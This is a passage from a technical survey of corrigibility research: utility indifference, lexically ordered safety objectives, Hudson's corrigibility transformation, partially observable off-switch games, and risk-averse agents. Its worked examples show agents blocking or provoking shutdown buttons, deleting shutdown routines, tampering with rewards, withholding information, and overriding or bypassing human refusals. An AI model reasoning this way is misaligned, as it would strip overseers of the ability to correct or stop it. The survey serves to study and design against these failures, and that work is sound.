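| Payoff for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block it | Provoke a press | Choice |
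|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | 0.9 | Block |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 | Leave alone |
| 20 | 12 | 9 | 18.9 | Provoke |

Soares and colleagues prove that both failures occur in general if the payoff is low or high enough. They disappear if the payoff equals what the agent could have earned had nobody pressed the button. Since this amount changes as the agent's prospects change, Armstrong proposed that the agent calculate the compensation as it goes:

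θ = best expected value under the normal goal − best expected value under the shutdown goal

Arbital credits Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein with finding the flaw, which is the minus sign in the formula for θ. Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 and a clean shutdown scores 3, so θ is 7 and shutting down is worth 10 in total. If the agent deletes its shutdown routine and someone then presses the button, the best available result under the shutdown goal is a disaster scoring −50. But θ rises to 60, so the total is still 10. The agent loses nothing by deleting the routine, and will do so if that saves it any effort. If θ doesn't adjust this way, the agent will disapprove of its future self using a different value of θ and will have a reason to prevent it.

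Another version has the agent calculate as if the probability of the button being pressed were fixed, for example at 25%, so that it gains nothing by changing the real probability. Suppose an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth. The agent can seize the button and commit to pressing it only if the asteroid strikes. It scores its normal goal only over the worlds where nobody pressed the button, and in all of those the asteroid misses. It therefore acts as if it had cut the chance of an impact to 25%. It could appear to improve its odds in a lottery the same way.

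Indifference works better for simpler agents. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed that a standard Q-learning agent, which values each situation by the best move available from there, doesn't learn to avoid situations where people interrupt it. They assumed an agent that can't modify itself, so the result doesn't cover one that could delete its shutdown routine.

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* summarizes further objections to indifference from Soares and colleagues. The compensation depends on what the agent expects to earn, so the agent gains by persuading itself, just before shutdown, that it was about to do extremely well. Indifference also doesn't stop the agent from creating successors that refuse correction, or give it a reason to maintain equipment that it would use only during a shutdown.

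Indifference is attractive because it doesn't require the normal goal to be right. Designers still need compensation that stays exact as circumstances change and a correct description of safe shutdown, which Soares and colleagues call a difficult problem in its own right.

### Objectives in strict order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) scores an agent's deference separately from its task, and gives deference so much weight that the task can't outweigh it. A no-go proposition motivates the design. It covers agents that maximize the discounted sum of a single reward, in environments where shutting down gives a reward of 0 forever. In these environments, tampering with the reward makes it more than twice the largest genuine reward at every later step, and some states that people would consider catastrophic have a positive reward by mistake.

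Suppose the largest genuine reward is 1 per step and tampering yields 2.1. The agent tampers as soon as it can. It also refuses to shut down whenever it expects more than 0 reward from continuing, and it will go through a catastrophe if a large enough reward follows. Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria across all such environments.

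This is narrower than it sounds. The proposition fixes the payoff for shutdown at 0, which excludes compensation like Armstrong's, and it assumes that the agent values tampered rewards as much as genuine ones. Nayebi's own agent also adds its scores into a single number. It escapes the no-go result because of what the scores measure:

1. Deference: +1 for proposing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without permission or for switching itself off.
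2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, otherwise −1.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing a range of other quantities, compared with doing nothing.
5. The task, worth between −B and B.

The weights on the scores must satisfy certain inequalities. If B is 10 and the smallest nonzero impact penalty is 1, weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy them. Waiting then beats acting alone by 86 points on deference, and the task score can offset at most 20 of those points. So the hedge robot would wait for its owner's answer even if it were certain that she would wrongly refuse. Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always waits, leaves the switch working and tells the truth.

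The designers no longer need to get human values right, but they do need good measures of deference, switch access, truth and impact. If the agent learns these measures, its chance of acting without approval, lying or having an avoidable impact has an upper bound proportional to the error in what it learned. With the weights above, perfect planning and an error of 0.01 in the total score, the bound is about 9%. The paper's abstract refers to mean-squared error, but the theorem requires the error to stay below the limit in every possible history. A network can be accurate on average and badly wrong in rare situations, and an agent that maximizes the learned score has a reason to seek out those situations.

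For longer tasks, the guarantee also requires an agent that cares very little about the future. Nayebi says the discount factor γ, which sets how much the next step's reward counts relative to the current one, must be below 1/3 in the most favorable case. But the paper's own condition requires γ to be below 1/9, because the fourth weight must exceed 2γ / (1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, and each of the first three must be larger than the fourth. A reward two steps away would then count for little more than 1% of an immediate one. For higher discount factors, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards.

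In the 2025 paper, Nayebi called this the first implementable framework for corrigibility and suggested how to calculate each score in current language models. In a version published in February 2026, Nayebi instead calls it a formal solution and says it is not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs".

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson changes how an agent earns reward for an existing goal, so that the agent does the same work but accepts updates to that goal. Shutdown counts as an update that makes shutting down the new goal. The method starts by letting the agent refuse updates without penalty. With every action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or reject any update that arrives.

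Suppose finishing a job is worth 10, unplugging the off switch first subtracts 1, and the human is going to order the agent to stop.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the job, reject the stop | 10 | 10 |
| Do the job, accept the stop | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the switch, reject | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the original goal, the agent would reject the stop, since that loses less reward than unplugging the switch. The transformation gives the agent an immediate reward for each action. This reward equals what the agent predicts it would get from the action under the original goal if it rejected updates, whether or not it does, plus a small bonus for accepting them (0.5 here). The agent cares only about this immediate reward, so its best choice is to start the job, leave the switch alone and accept the stop.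 If it could not reject the stop without losing reward, it would compare 0 for being stopped with 9 for unplugging the switch under the original goal, and would unplug it.

This avoids two problems with indifference. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it is too late to gain by altering its own beliefs. The bonus is for being willing to accept updates, whether or not one arrives, so the agent has no reason to provoke one. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't value preventing updates for its own sake, and that it doesn't reduce performance before an update arrives, provided that the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whichever of the two goals the agent has.

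The designers have to specify which channels are proper ones for updates and ensure that the agent loses utility by disrupting them, because it might still disrupt a channel if it lost nothing by doing so. The agent's predictions also have to be fairly accurate. In the example, an agent that overestimated the value of unplugging the switch by more than 1 would unplug it, and the bonus wouldn't prevent this because it applies to both actions. To handle successors, the designers must identify every action that creates an incorrigible agent and give the original agent a way to reject updates to all its descendants.

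Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. In one, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal, and each tile had a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile represented a proper shutdown order and the other an improper one, and the agent could disable either by pressing a button. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted the proper shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, which is nearly every time the order came. No other agent did so in more than 9.4% of runs. An agent that couldn't refuse orders pressed the button that disabled the proper tile in 62.5% of runs. This is good evidence that forcing an agent to obey an order can teach it to prevent the order from arriving.

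The other gridworld tested a change of goal. The agent earned reward for picking any fruit, but picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update to a policy that picked only ripe ones. Where fruit was plentiful, the transformed agent accepted the update in about 98% of trials, and a standard agent in 5%. An agent that couldn't refuse the update mostly avoided the supervised fruit. A large reward for accepting raised acceptance to 96% where fruit was plentiful, but only to 74% where it was scarce, compared with 95% for the transformed agent.

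The comparison with agents rewarded for accepting shutdown may make the transformation look better than it is. In the shutdown test, one such agent earned 128 for accepting a proper shutdown and 32 for reaching the goal, yet it accepted in only 9.4% of runs. It clearly hadn't learned to maximize its reward, perhaps because all the agents began by practicing actions that rejected shutdown. The experiments therefore show both that the transformed goal gives agents the right incentives and that agents learn it more easily. Hudson calls the results preliminary and says tests on language models are still needed.

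### The reply about mistaken orders

No paper from 2026 seems to respond directly to Nayebi's or Hudson's construction. *The Veto Variable* treats human override as a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. It says the strongest available reply to its case comes from designs that don't rely on uncertainty about the objective, but it also describes a stably indifferent agent as an unsolved design problem.

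Those who prefer uncertainty object more generally that an agent bound to obey will also obey mistaken orders. Milli and colleagues showed that this makes a blindly obedient robot worse than one with a correct model. An indifferent agent has a different fault, since it has no positive reason to want the button to work.

A robot that obeys its owner's mistakes can lose little compared with what it would lose by acting on its own. In the earlier case, the hedge robot's owner wrongly refuses 25% of good proposals and wrongly allows 10% of bad ones. On the robot's posterior, a rule that makes it ask lowers expected value by only 0.05 compared with cutting at once. But if the robot has misread the evidence, and the correct probabilities are 35% for tidiness, 15% for hardly caring and 50% for the birds, cutting is worth −6.2 and asking is worth 1.85, so the rule gains 8.05. The rule therefore raises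 expected value overall if the chance of such a misreading is above about 0.6%.

A defender of uncertainty can answer that the robot should include this 0.6% in its own calculations, and would then ask without a rule. That works if the robot judges its own reliability correctly. The designers can estimate its reliability independently, using evidence such as the record of similar robots, and a binding rule lets them act on their estimate even when the robot disagrees.

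But how well binding rules work depends on the people who give the orders. Nayebi proves this with a case where acting is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1 and the overseer approves everything. The agent asks permission and tells the truth, but still does harm because the overseer approves the action. To show that the design benefits people, Nayebi has to assume that the overseer stops an action whenever her information favors stopping it, and that shutting down isn't harmful on average. The design also makes no exception for emergencies when nobody is available to answer, because the agent loses as many points on deference for switching itself off as for acting alone.

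Thorstad defines the shutdown problem relative to particular circumstances, since the right response to a shutdown request may vary with them. For example, an agent landing an aircraft should perhaps finish before it shuts down. But if the agent decides which circumstances it is in, whether it accepts correction again depends on its beliefs. A belief about whether it is landing an aircraft is still easier to check than a belief about value.

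Benavoli and colleagues want both uncertainty and a separate rule. Their robot stays uncertain about its user's preferences, but a shutdown order takes strict priority over everything else, so no amount of success at the task can outweigh it. They also identify one reason why people's orders look mistaken. A person who has to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently on different days, and the robot will take her for less rational than she is. They therefore let her leave the options unranked. However, a robot that followed strict priority literally might spend all day testing its off switch, because it would give up any amount of useful work to make itself slightly more certain to obey.

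## When the human may err or know less than the agent

A binding rule makes an agent ask even when it expects a wrong answer. An expected-value agent asks only if the human's answer is good enough, and the more confident the agent is, the better that answer has to be. For normally distributed beliefs and a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, found that the agent defers exactly when its average estimate μ lies within σ²/(2λ) of zero. In the earlier case with μ at 10 and λ at 5, σ must be at least 10 for the agent to defer.

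### How much error an agent tolerates

Neth shows the same effect with the hotel example, using the version where Rob considers every utility from −10 to 90 equally likely. Booking outright is worth 40, and asking was worth 40.5 when Alice's answers were reliable. Now suppose that she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whichever answer is right. There is a 90% chance that she would like the hotel, with an average utility of 45, and she then accepts with probability 1 − ε. There is a 10% chance that she would dislike it, with an average of −5, and she then accepts by mistake with probability ε. Deferring is therefore worth

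0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, and Rob then books without asking.

As long as booking looks good on average, the condition that Wängberg and colleagues derived puts the highest error rate that Rob tolerates at L / (G + L). Here G is the expected gain from the cases where the hotel is good, and L is the expected loss from the cases where it is bad. The same calculation for the other two hotels gives:

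| Range of U | G | L | Highest error rate at which Rob asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 18 | 8 | 30.8% |
| −10 to 90 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to 99 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 0.01% |

No matter how rarely Alice errs, Rob will book without asking her if he is confident enough. Neth expects errors because Rob may mishear a "yes" as a "no", and Alice may lie, deceive herself or answer strategically. Designers could try to make Rob assign zero probability to misleading answers, but Neth doubts that this is feasible. An agent that naive about people would also do badly at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

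As with that condition in general, these limits are too low if Alice errs mostly when little is at stake.

### Listening without having to obey

If ε is 2%, deferring is worth 39.68, slightly less than booking outright. But Rob could also ask, hear the answer and then decide for itself.

If Alice refuses, there are two explanations. The chance that she would like the hotel and refuses by mistake is 0.9 × 0.02 = 1.8%, and the chance that she would dislike it and refuses correctly is 0.1 × 0.98 = 9.8%. After a refusal, Rob is therefore about 84% sure that she doesn't want the room. Booking it still has a positive expected value:

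(0.018 × 45 − 0.098 × 5) / 0.116 ≈ 2.8

Rob books anyway, because the average gain if she is mistaken is nine times the average loss if she is right. Rob books whatever she answers, so listening is worth 40, the same as not asking. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which applies to listening but not to promising to obey. An agent can therefore value information about what people want, listen to every objection, and still go ahead.

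Whether Rob defers now depends on its prior. Designers turned to reward uncertainty because a correct reward function is hard to write down, but Neth points out that the right prior over people's preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. Suppose Rob uses the range −10 to 90 when the evidence supports only −40 to 60. With ε at 2%, Rob calculates that booking without asking gains 0.32 compared with deferring. Under the range the evidence supports, booking without asking is worth 10 and deferring is worth 17.48, so it loses 7.48. Alice can't correct this by refusing, since Rob would book after a refusal too.

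Neth also discusses Russell's example of an agent considering a plan that would stop climate change but permanently turn the sky orange. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the plan is worth +100 to people. If it expects a loss of 100 in the remaining 1% of cases, it asks only if people answer wrongly less than 1% of the time. If it expects a loss of 5,000 in those cases, it asks as long as they answer wrongly less than about 34% of the time. A larger possible loss therefore favors asking, but only if the agent's prior accounts for it.

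### The dilemma for provable guarantees

Russell considers the off-switch theorem a step towards "provably beneficial AI". Neth replies that such a proof faces a dilemma. One can prove that an agent will defer under strong assumptions, namely that it meets the conditions of Good's theorem and has perfect access to people's preferences. But real agents may not meet these conditions. For example, exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes prefer not to learn. Weaker assumptions cover more agents but don't guarantee deference. Neth accepts that some set of assumptions in between might work, but thinks we know too little about future agents to tell.

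Neth argues that deferring in almost every case isn't enough to make an agent safe, because a single failure could be irreversible and misleading answers are too common to assume that failures would be extremely rare. This is a good objection to relying on the theorem as a guarantee, but Neth doesn't estimate how often a well-designed agent would refuse to defer.

### An assistant with private information

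So far the human has known U, even if she sometimes reported it badly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human and the assistant each see only part of the situation, but the moves and the shared payoff are the same as in the original game. The human is perfectly rational and asking her does not lower the payoff, so under the original theorem the assistant would always defer.

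In one example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code of a legacy or a modern type, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

| Her version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
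| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. On version 1.0, the user expects an average of −1 from running the code, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she expects +2, so she allows it. The average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The assistant does better if it runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. The legacy code then contributes 3 − 1 = 2. The user can infer from a question that the code is modern, so she refuses it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0, which contributes 5. The average is 7/4, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of strategies does as well.

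If the assistant asked about legacy code and the user kept giving these answers, she would block it on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it fails. Her answers are reasonable given what she knows, but they are always wrong for legacy code.

Garber and colleagues also prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if its information adds nothing relevant to what the human knows, and that it never needs to defer if her information adds nothing to its own. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, because the human knows U and the assistant has no private evidence about it. With real systems, the human and the assistant often each know something useful that the other doesn't.

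### Why more information can reduce deference

It would be natural to give the human more information so that the assistant has more reason to ask her. This can backfire. In a variant of the file example, there are three versions of the operating system, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code:

| Her version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

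If the user can see only the first digit of her version, the best assistant always asks, and she allows the code only on 2.0. If she can see the full version number, she also allows the code on 1.1. That choice is right for type B code but wrong for type A, so the best assistant now runs type A code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

Giving the assistant less information can also reduce deference. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer. If it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it acts alone only when there are many and otherwise asks. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases.

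Communication seems a better remedy. In the original file example, if the assistant tells the user which type of code it has, it can always defer, and the average payoff rises to 2. In general, an assistant that can tell the human everything it has observed never has to act alone. But a channel that is too narrow can make the assistant defer less than it would with no channel.

To see how, suppose the assistant observes X, Y or Z, and the human is in one of four situations. All twelve combinations are equally likely, and acting has these payoffs:

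| Her situation | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| 2 | −20 | +10 | −2 |
| 3 | −20 | −20 | +3 |
| 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

This example is rescaled from the paper, with one payoff raised from 2 to 3 because the published numbers produce a tie. The results below are totals over the twelve combinations.

With no messages, the assistant does best by always asking. The human then allows the action only in situation 4, for a total of 60, compared with 59 if the assistant acts alone on Z. If the assistant can send one of two messages, it does best by telling the human whether it has seen X or Y and acting alone on Z, for a total of 79. If it also asked about Z, Z would have to share a message with X or Y, and the total would be 78. With three messages, it can report exactly what it has seen, so it goes back to always asking, for a total of 83.

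The second message makes her decisions about X and Y much better, but only if the assistant doesn't defer to her in Z. Garber and colleagues show that if Z is common enough, adding one message can take an assistant from always deferring to almost never deferring. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice, but designers can't assume that every improvement in communication will increase deference.

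### When the human ignores the meaning of a question

In the file example, the user infers something from being asked, which real people may not do. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores what a question implies, and find that an assistant can still defer to her less when she is better informed. Giving her more information can even lower the payoff, so an assistant that controls what she sees may have a reason to withhold information from her.

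Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a related failure. A warehouse robot is about to make a fast grasp from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, but the operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. The grasp is worth −840 to her if there is a hazard and +430 if there isn't, so she expects

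0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and would let the robot go ahead. She must decide whether she is willing to intervene before she knows whether the robot has asked. The robot foresees that asking would cost 100 and change nothing, so it goes ahead, and the stack will probably topple.

If the robot and the operator both understood a question to mean "there is a hazard", the operator would step in. Tong calculates that this convention would raise the expected payoff by 96 compared with never asking, even if the robot thought it only 50% likely that the operator had these values. But part of the harm arises because the robot in this game can only act or ask, while the original off-switch game would also let it abstain.

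### When an outsider could endorse not deferring

A defender of these agents can reply that they are right not to defer, because obeying a refusal helps no one when the refusal is probably a mistake or comes from someone who lacks a crucial fact. The assistant that runs legacy code without asking gives its user a better result on average than one that always asks. Milli and colleagues made the same point about people who give mistaken orders.

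This reply is correct if the agent's beliefs are sound, which Garber and colleagues ensure by assuming that both players know the true payoffs. Suppose that running legacy code on version 2.0 deletes the wrong files, for a payoff of −20, and that the user knows this but the assistant still believes the payoff is −1. Running legacy code without asking now gives an average payoff of (3 − 20 + 5) / 4 = −3. If the assistant always asked, the user would refuse on both versions and the payoff would be 0. The assistant's reasoning is the same as before, so nobody could tell from that alone whether to trust it.

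Neth likewise says that Rob's refusal to defer looks acceptable from the outside if Rob has a reasonable prior, and can look very bad if it doesn't. With ε at 2%, booking without asking gains 0.32 if the right range is −10 to 90 and loses 7.48 if it is −40 to 60. If those are the only two possibilities, an outside observer should want Rob to ask whenever the chance of the second is above about 4%. The observer therefore needs evidence for Rob's prior that doesn't come from Rob to endorse its choice, such as a record of how similar guests rated similar hotels.

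Garber and colleagues add that the payoff in their game may not capture everything the human cares about. For example, she may want a say in what happens to her files, even if asking her lowers the average payoff.

### What a substitute would have to do

A substitute for corrigibility would have to make Rob ask Alice even when she errs at a realistic rate, and then accept her refusal even when Rob calculates that overriding it is better. Making Rob curious about Alice's preferences isn't enough, because Rob can listen to her and book anyway. The substitute also has to work when Rob's prior is wrong, since otherwise the designers would again have to specify what people want.

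Always deferring lowers the payoff when the agent is right. The loss is 0.32 in the hotel example with ε at 2%, and 0.75 in the file example without communication. Nayebi accepts this kind of loss and uses an adapted version of the partially observable game for the single-round proof that the agent always waits. The loss in the file example would disappear if the agent had a channel wide enough to send the human everything relevant it knows, so a good substitute for corrigibility should also give the agent a reason to share its information before the human decides.

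*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* asks whether designers could use what they know about human utilities to choose priors that favor deferring. Such a prior might make Rob ask on the first day. But if Rob keeps learning about Alice, the prior will matter less, and Rob may become confident enough to stop asking.

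## Whether a risk-averse agent leaves its off switch alone

An expected-value Rob stops asking Alice about the hotel once her error rate passes 1.2%. A moderately cautious Rob, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes, keeps asking at higher error rates, but a more cautious one switches itself off without asking. If switching off could do serious harm, a cautious agent may bypass the human when an expected-value agent would defer. Unless a source is named, the figures below are this report's own calculations from the definitions already given, not published results.

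### If the human never errs

Suppose for now that Alice is always right and that the agent loses nothing by asking her. As in the off-switch paper, deferring then yields max(U, 0), which, for any value of U, is at least as good as booking or switching off.

A decision rule respects dominance if it never prefers one option to another that does at least as well in every possible case. Any rule with this property ranks deferring at least as high as acting or abstaining. Dominance is a very weak requirement. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, criticize theories in which agents dislike unclear probabilities, but note that every formal version they know of assumes dominance. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the tail average respects it too. So does the worst-case rule, since raising some of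 an option's payoffs can't lower the worst one.

This argument is stronger than Theorem 1 of the off-switch paper in that it compares payoffs case by case and uses no probabilities over U, so a bad prior can't make deferring look worse than acting. But it requires the agent to be sure that the human's answer is right. It also allows ties, so an agent that ranks asking and switching off equally may do either.

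### How caution changes the value of asking

Take the version of the hotel example in which Rob considers every utility from −10 to 90 equally likely, and suppose Rob ranks its options by their worst 15% of outcomes. If Rob books without asking, the worst 15% are the hotels worth between −10 and 5, which average −2.5. Switching off is worth 0. If Rob asks, Alice turns down the 10% of hotels that are bad for her, so those cases yield 0. The next 5% are hotels worth between 0 and 5, with an average of 2.5. Deferring is therefore worth

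(0.10 × 0 + 0.05 × 2.5) / 0.15 ≈ 0.83

Rob asks. Deferring now beats booking outright by 3.33, compared with only 0.5 for an expected-value agent.

The paper on corrupted feedback gives another formula for the tail average that explains this increase. In this formula, the tail average is the lowest expected value that an opponent can produce by changing an option's probabilities without multiplying any of them by more than 1/α. With α at 15%, the opponent can raise the chance of a bad hotel from 10% to about 67%. The harm that Alice prevents, 0.5 under the original probabilities, therefore counts for 0.5 / 0.15 = 3.33.

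The same calculation for other values of α gives:

| Tail α | Bypass | Abstain | Defer | Gain from deferring over the next best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain average) | 40 | 0 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 15% | −2.5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10% | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gain is largest at 20%, where Rob would otherwise be undecided between booking and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same for expected-value agents, which have the most reason to ask when their average estimate of U is zero. Caution lowers the value of acting from 40 towards 0, so a confident agent starts to behave like an undecided one. Beyond 20%, switching off becomes the main alternative to asking, and the gain shrinks as caution increases.

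With α at 10%, the tail contains only the hotels that Alice would refuse, so deferring and abstaining both score 0. Rob has no reason to prefer asking to abstaining, and if asking reduces the payoff at all, it switches itself off. A fixed reduction in an option's payoff lowers its tail average by the same amount, so the last column also gives the largest reduction that each agent would accept in order to ask. If asking reduces the payoff by one unit, an expected-value Rob books without asking, a Rob with α at 20% asks, and a Rob with α at 15% switches itself off.

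A worst-case agent is in the same position as the 10% agent. If the hotel is bad for Alice under even one of the agent's hypotheses, asking and switching off tie at 0, however good the hotel looks under the others. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent with no reason to press its own shutdown button, but the smallest inconvenience would give this agent a reason to press it.

### If her answers can be wrong

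Now suppose again that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε. Deferring now produces a harmful booking with probability 0.1ε, and the average harm is 5. It produces 0 with probability 0.1 + 0.8ε, because she either rightly refuses a bad hotel or wrongly refuses a good one. With α at 15%, this leaves 0.05 − 0.9ε of the tail for the least valuable of the good hotels that she accepts, as long as ε is below about 5.6%. The tail average is therefore

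[50 × (0.05 − 0.9ε)² / (1 − ε) − 0.5ε] / 0.15

At an error rate of 2%, this comes to 0.28, so Rob still asks. An expected-value Rob would book without asking. The two also respond differently to a refusal if they keep the final choice after hearing Alice's answer. The expected-value Rob still values booking at about 2.8, so it books anyway. The cautious Rob accepts the refusal because the worst 15% of the outcomes still possible average about −9.1. The cautious Rob asks and then obeys despite having the same beliefs as the expected-value Rob, which is the best evidence in the example that caution can replace an explicit rule of deference.

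The expression falls to zero when ε reaches about 3.5%. Past that point the cautious Rob switches itself off without asking. Other values of α give different limits:

| Tail α | Highest error rate at which Rob asks | What Rob does above it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2% | Books |
| 50% | 1.8% | Books |
| 20% | 8.1% | Books or switches off |
| 15% | 3.5% | Switches off |
| 10% | 0% | Switches off |

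Alice's average payoff drops abruptly at 3.5%, from about 39 when Rob asks her to nothing. A Rob that maximized expected value and ignored her entirely would get her 40. Nothing dangerous has happened, but she has lost a useful assistant because she became very slightly less reliable.

The best setting for α also depends on the task's possible payoffs. It is 20% here only because the tail average of booking reaches zero at that setting. For the hotel worth between −40 and 60, the tail average reaches zero at 80%. A designer who fixed α at 20% for every task would get an agent that readily asks about some decisions and refuses to take part in others.

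Under the worst-case rule, as with the 10% tail, any chance of human error stops the agent from deferring. Under the hypothesis that the hotel is worth −10, deferring is worth −10ε, which is negative for any error rate above zero. The agent therefore switches itself off rather than ask a human who is 99.9% reliable. Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this only because it has a separate rule for when to ask its mentor.

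Still, when switching off is worth 0 under every hypothesis, as in these examples, an agent using the tail average never bypasses the human where an expected-value agent with the same beliefs would defer. Compared with acting alone, deferring lets the human prevent harms but also lets her block gains by mistake. If acting has a positive tail average, the agent counts each prevented harm at least in full, but it counts a blocked gain only up to the value at the edge of the tail, because the blocked outcome moves into the tail and pushes out one with that value. With α at 50%, for example, the edge of the tail is at 40, so a wrongly refused hotel worth 80 counts as a loss of only 40. If acting has a negative tail average, the agent prefers switching off to acting anyway.

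### If switching off is the dangerous option

That result fails when switching off can do harm. Suppose a robot is heating a greenhouse on a freezing night. It is 90% sure that the owner has given up on the plants, in which case heating wastes fuel and is worth −5, while switching off is worth 0. If she treasures the plants, which has a 10% chance, heating is worth +10 and switching off is worth −100 because they will die. The robot can ask her, but she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time.

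If she has given up on the plants, deferring is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1. If she treasures them, it is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100) = −12.

| Option | Given up (90%) | Treasured (10%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | −1 | −12 | −2.1 | −12 |
| Bypass (keep heating) | −5 | +10 | −3.5 | −5 |
| Abstain (switch off) | 0 | −100 | −10 | −100 |

The expected-value robot defers, because deferring has the best average, −2.1. The worst-case robot keeps heating without giving her a chance to stop it, because heating has the best worst case, −5. A robot that judges each option by the average of its worst 15% of outcomes does the same, because heating scores −5, deferring about −17.7 and switching off about −66.7. In this example, caution makes the robot less willing to let someone switch it off.

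If the owner never erred, all three robots would defer, as the dominance argument implies. But the worst-case robot starts to bypass her when her error rate passes about 14%, while the expected-value robot defers until about 29%, so the worst-case robot is less deferential between those two rates.

Even if the worst-case robot did ask her, it would not obey her as long as it kept the final choice. If she tells it to stop, the probability that she treasures the plants falls from 10% to 2.7%. An expected-value robot would then value heating at −4.6 and switching off at −2.7, so it would stop. But the worst-case robot ignores how probable a hypothesis is once it is in the set, and a human who sometimes errs can't rule a hypothesis out. Its worst cases are still −5 for heating and −100 for switching off, so it keeps heating. If the set followed Cohen and Hutter's rule with β at 0.95, her order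 would remove the hypothesis that she treasures the plants, and the robot would stop. With β at 0.99, the hypothesis would stay in the set and the robot would keep heating, so the more pessimistic robot is harder to stop.

This case can't arise in the original off-switch game because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of switching off to 0 "without loss of generality". For an expected-value agent they are right. As in the hedge example, one can shift the values of all the options under a hypothesis by the same amount. In the greenhouse, setting the value of switching off to 0 leaves the first column unchanged and adds 100 to every number in the second. Since the second hypothesis has a 10% probability, every average rises by 10:

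| Option | Given up (90%) | Treasured (10%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer | −1 | +88 | +7.9 | −1 |
| Bypass | −5 | +110 | +6.5 | −5 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages keep the same order, so the expected-value robot still defers, but the order of the worst cases changes. Deferring used to score worst if the owner treasured the plants, and now scores worst if she has given up on them. Switching off goes from the lowest worst-case score to the highest, so the worst-case robot, which doesn't ask her on either scale, now switches itself off and lets the plants freeze.

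Minimax regret, a cautious rule that doesn't depend on the scale, also leads the robot to bypass its owner, so the bypassing is not just a product of the scale. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) contrasts this rule with the worst-case rule. Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available under the same hypothesis, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Heating falls short by at most 5, deferring by at most 22 and switching off by at most 110, so the robot heats. It bypasses the owner once her error rate passes about 4.5%. In the hotel example, an agent following the same rule asks Alice until her error rate reaches 11%, and then books without her.

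The greenhouse numbers were chosen to produce this result, which depends on shutdown being able to do far more harm than carrying on. Designers can often prevent that harm, for example by fitting a backup heater that works when the robot is off. This is harder for an aircraft in flight or a patient on a ventilator. Designers of a cautious agent therefore need to consider what happens after shutdown as well as what the agent might do if it stays on.

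### Why a cautious agent may refuse free information

In the examples so far, deferring means carrying out the human's decision. An agent could instead listen to the human's answer and then choose for itself. Under the conditions of Good's theorem, an expected-value agent expects to lose nothing by listening, but a cautious agent may prefer not to hear the answer.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein show this for the worst-case rule, with an example based on a famous thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown mixture. The agent will draw one ball and can choose between two bets, each of which pays 10 if it wins:

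- "Red or yellow" wins with a probability of exactly 2/3, so it is worth 6.67.
- "Black or yellow" wins with a probability between 1/3 and 1, depending on the mixture, so its worst-case value is 3.33.

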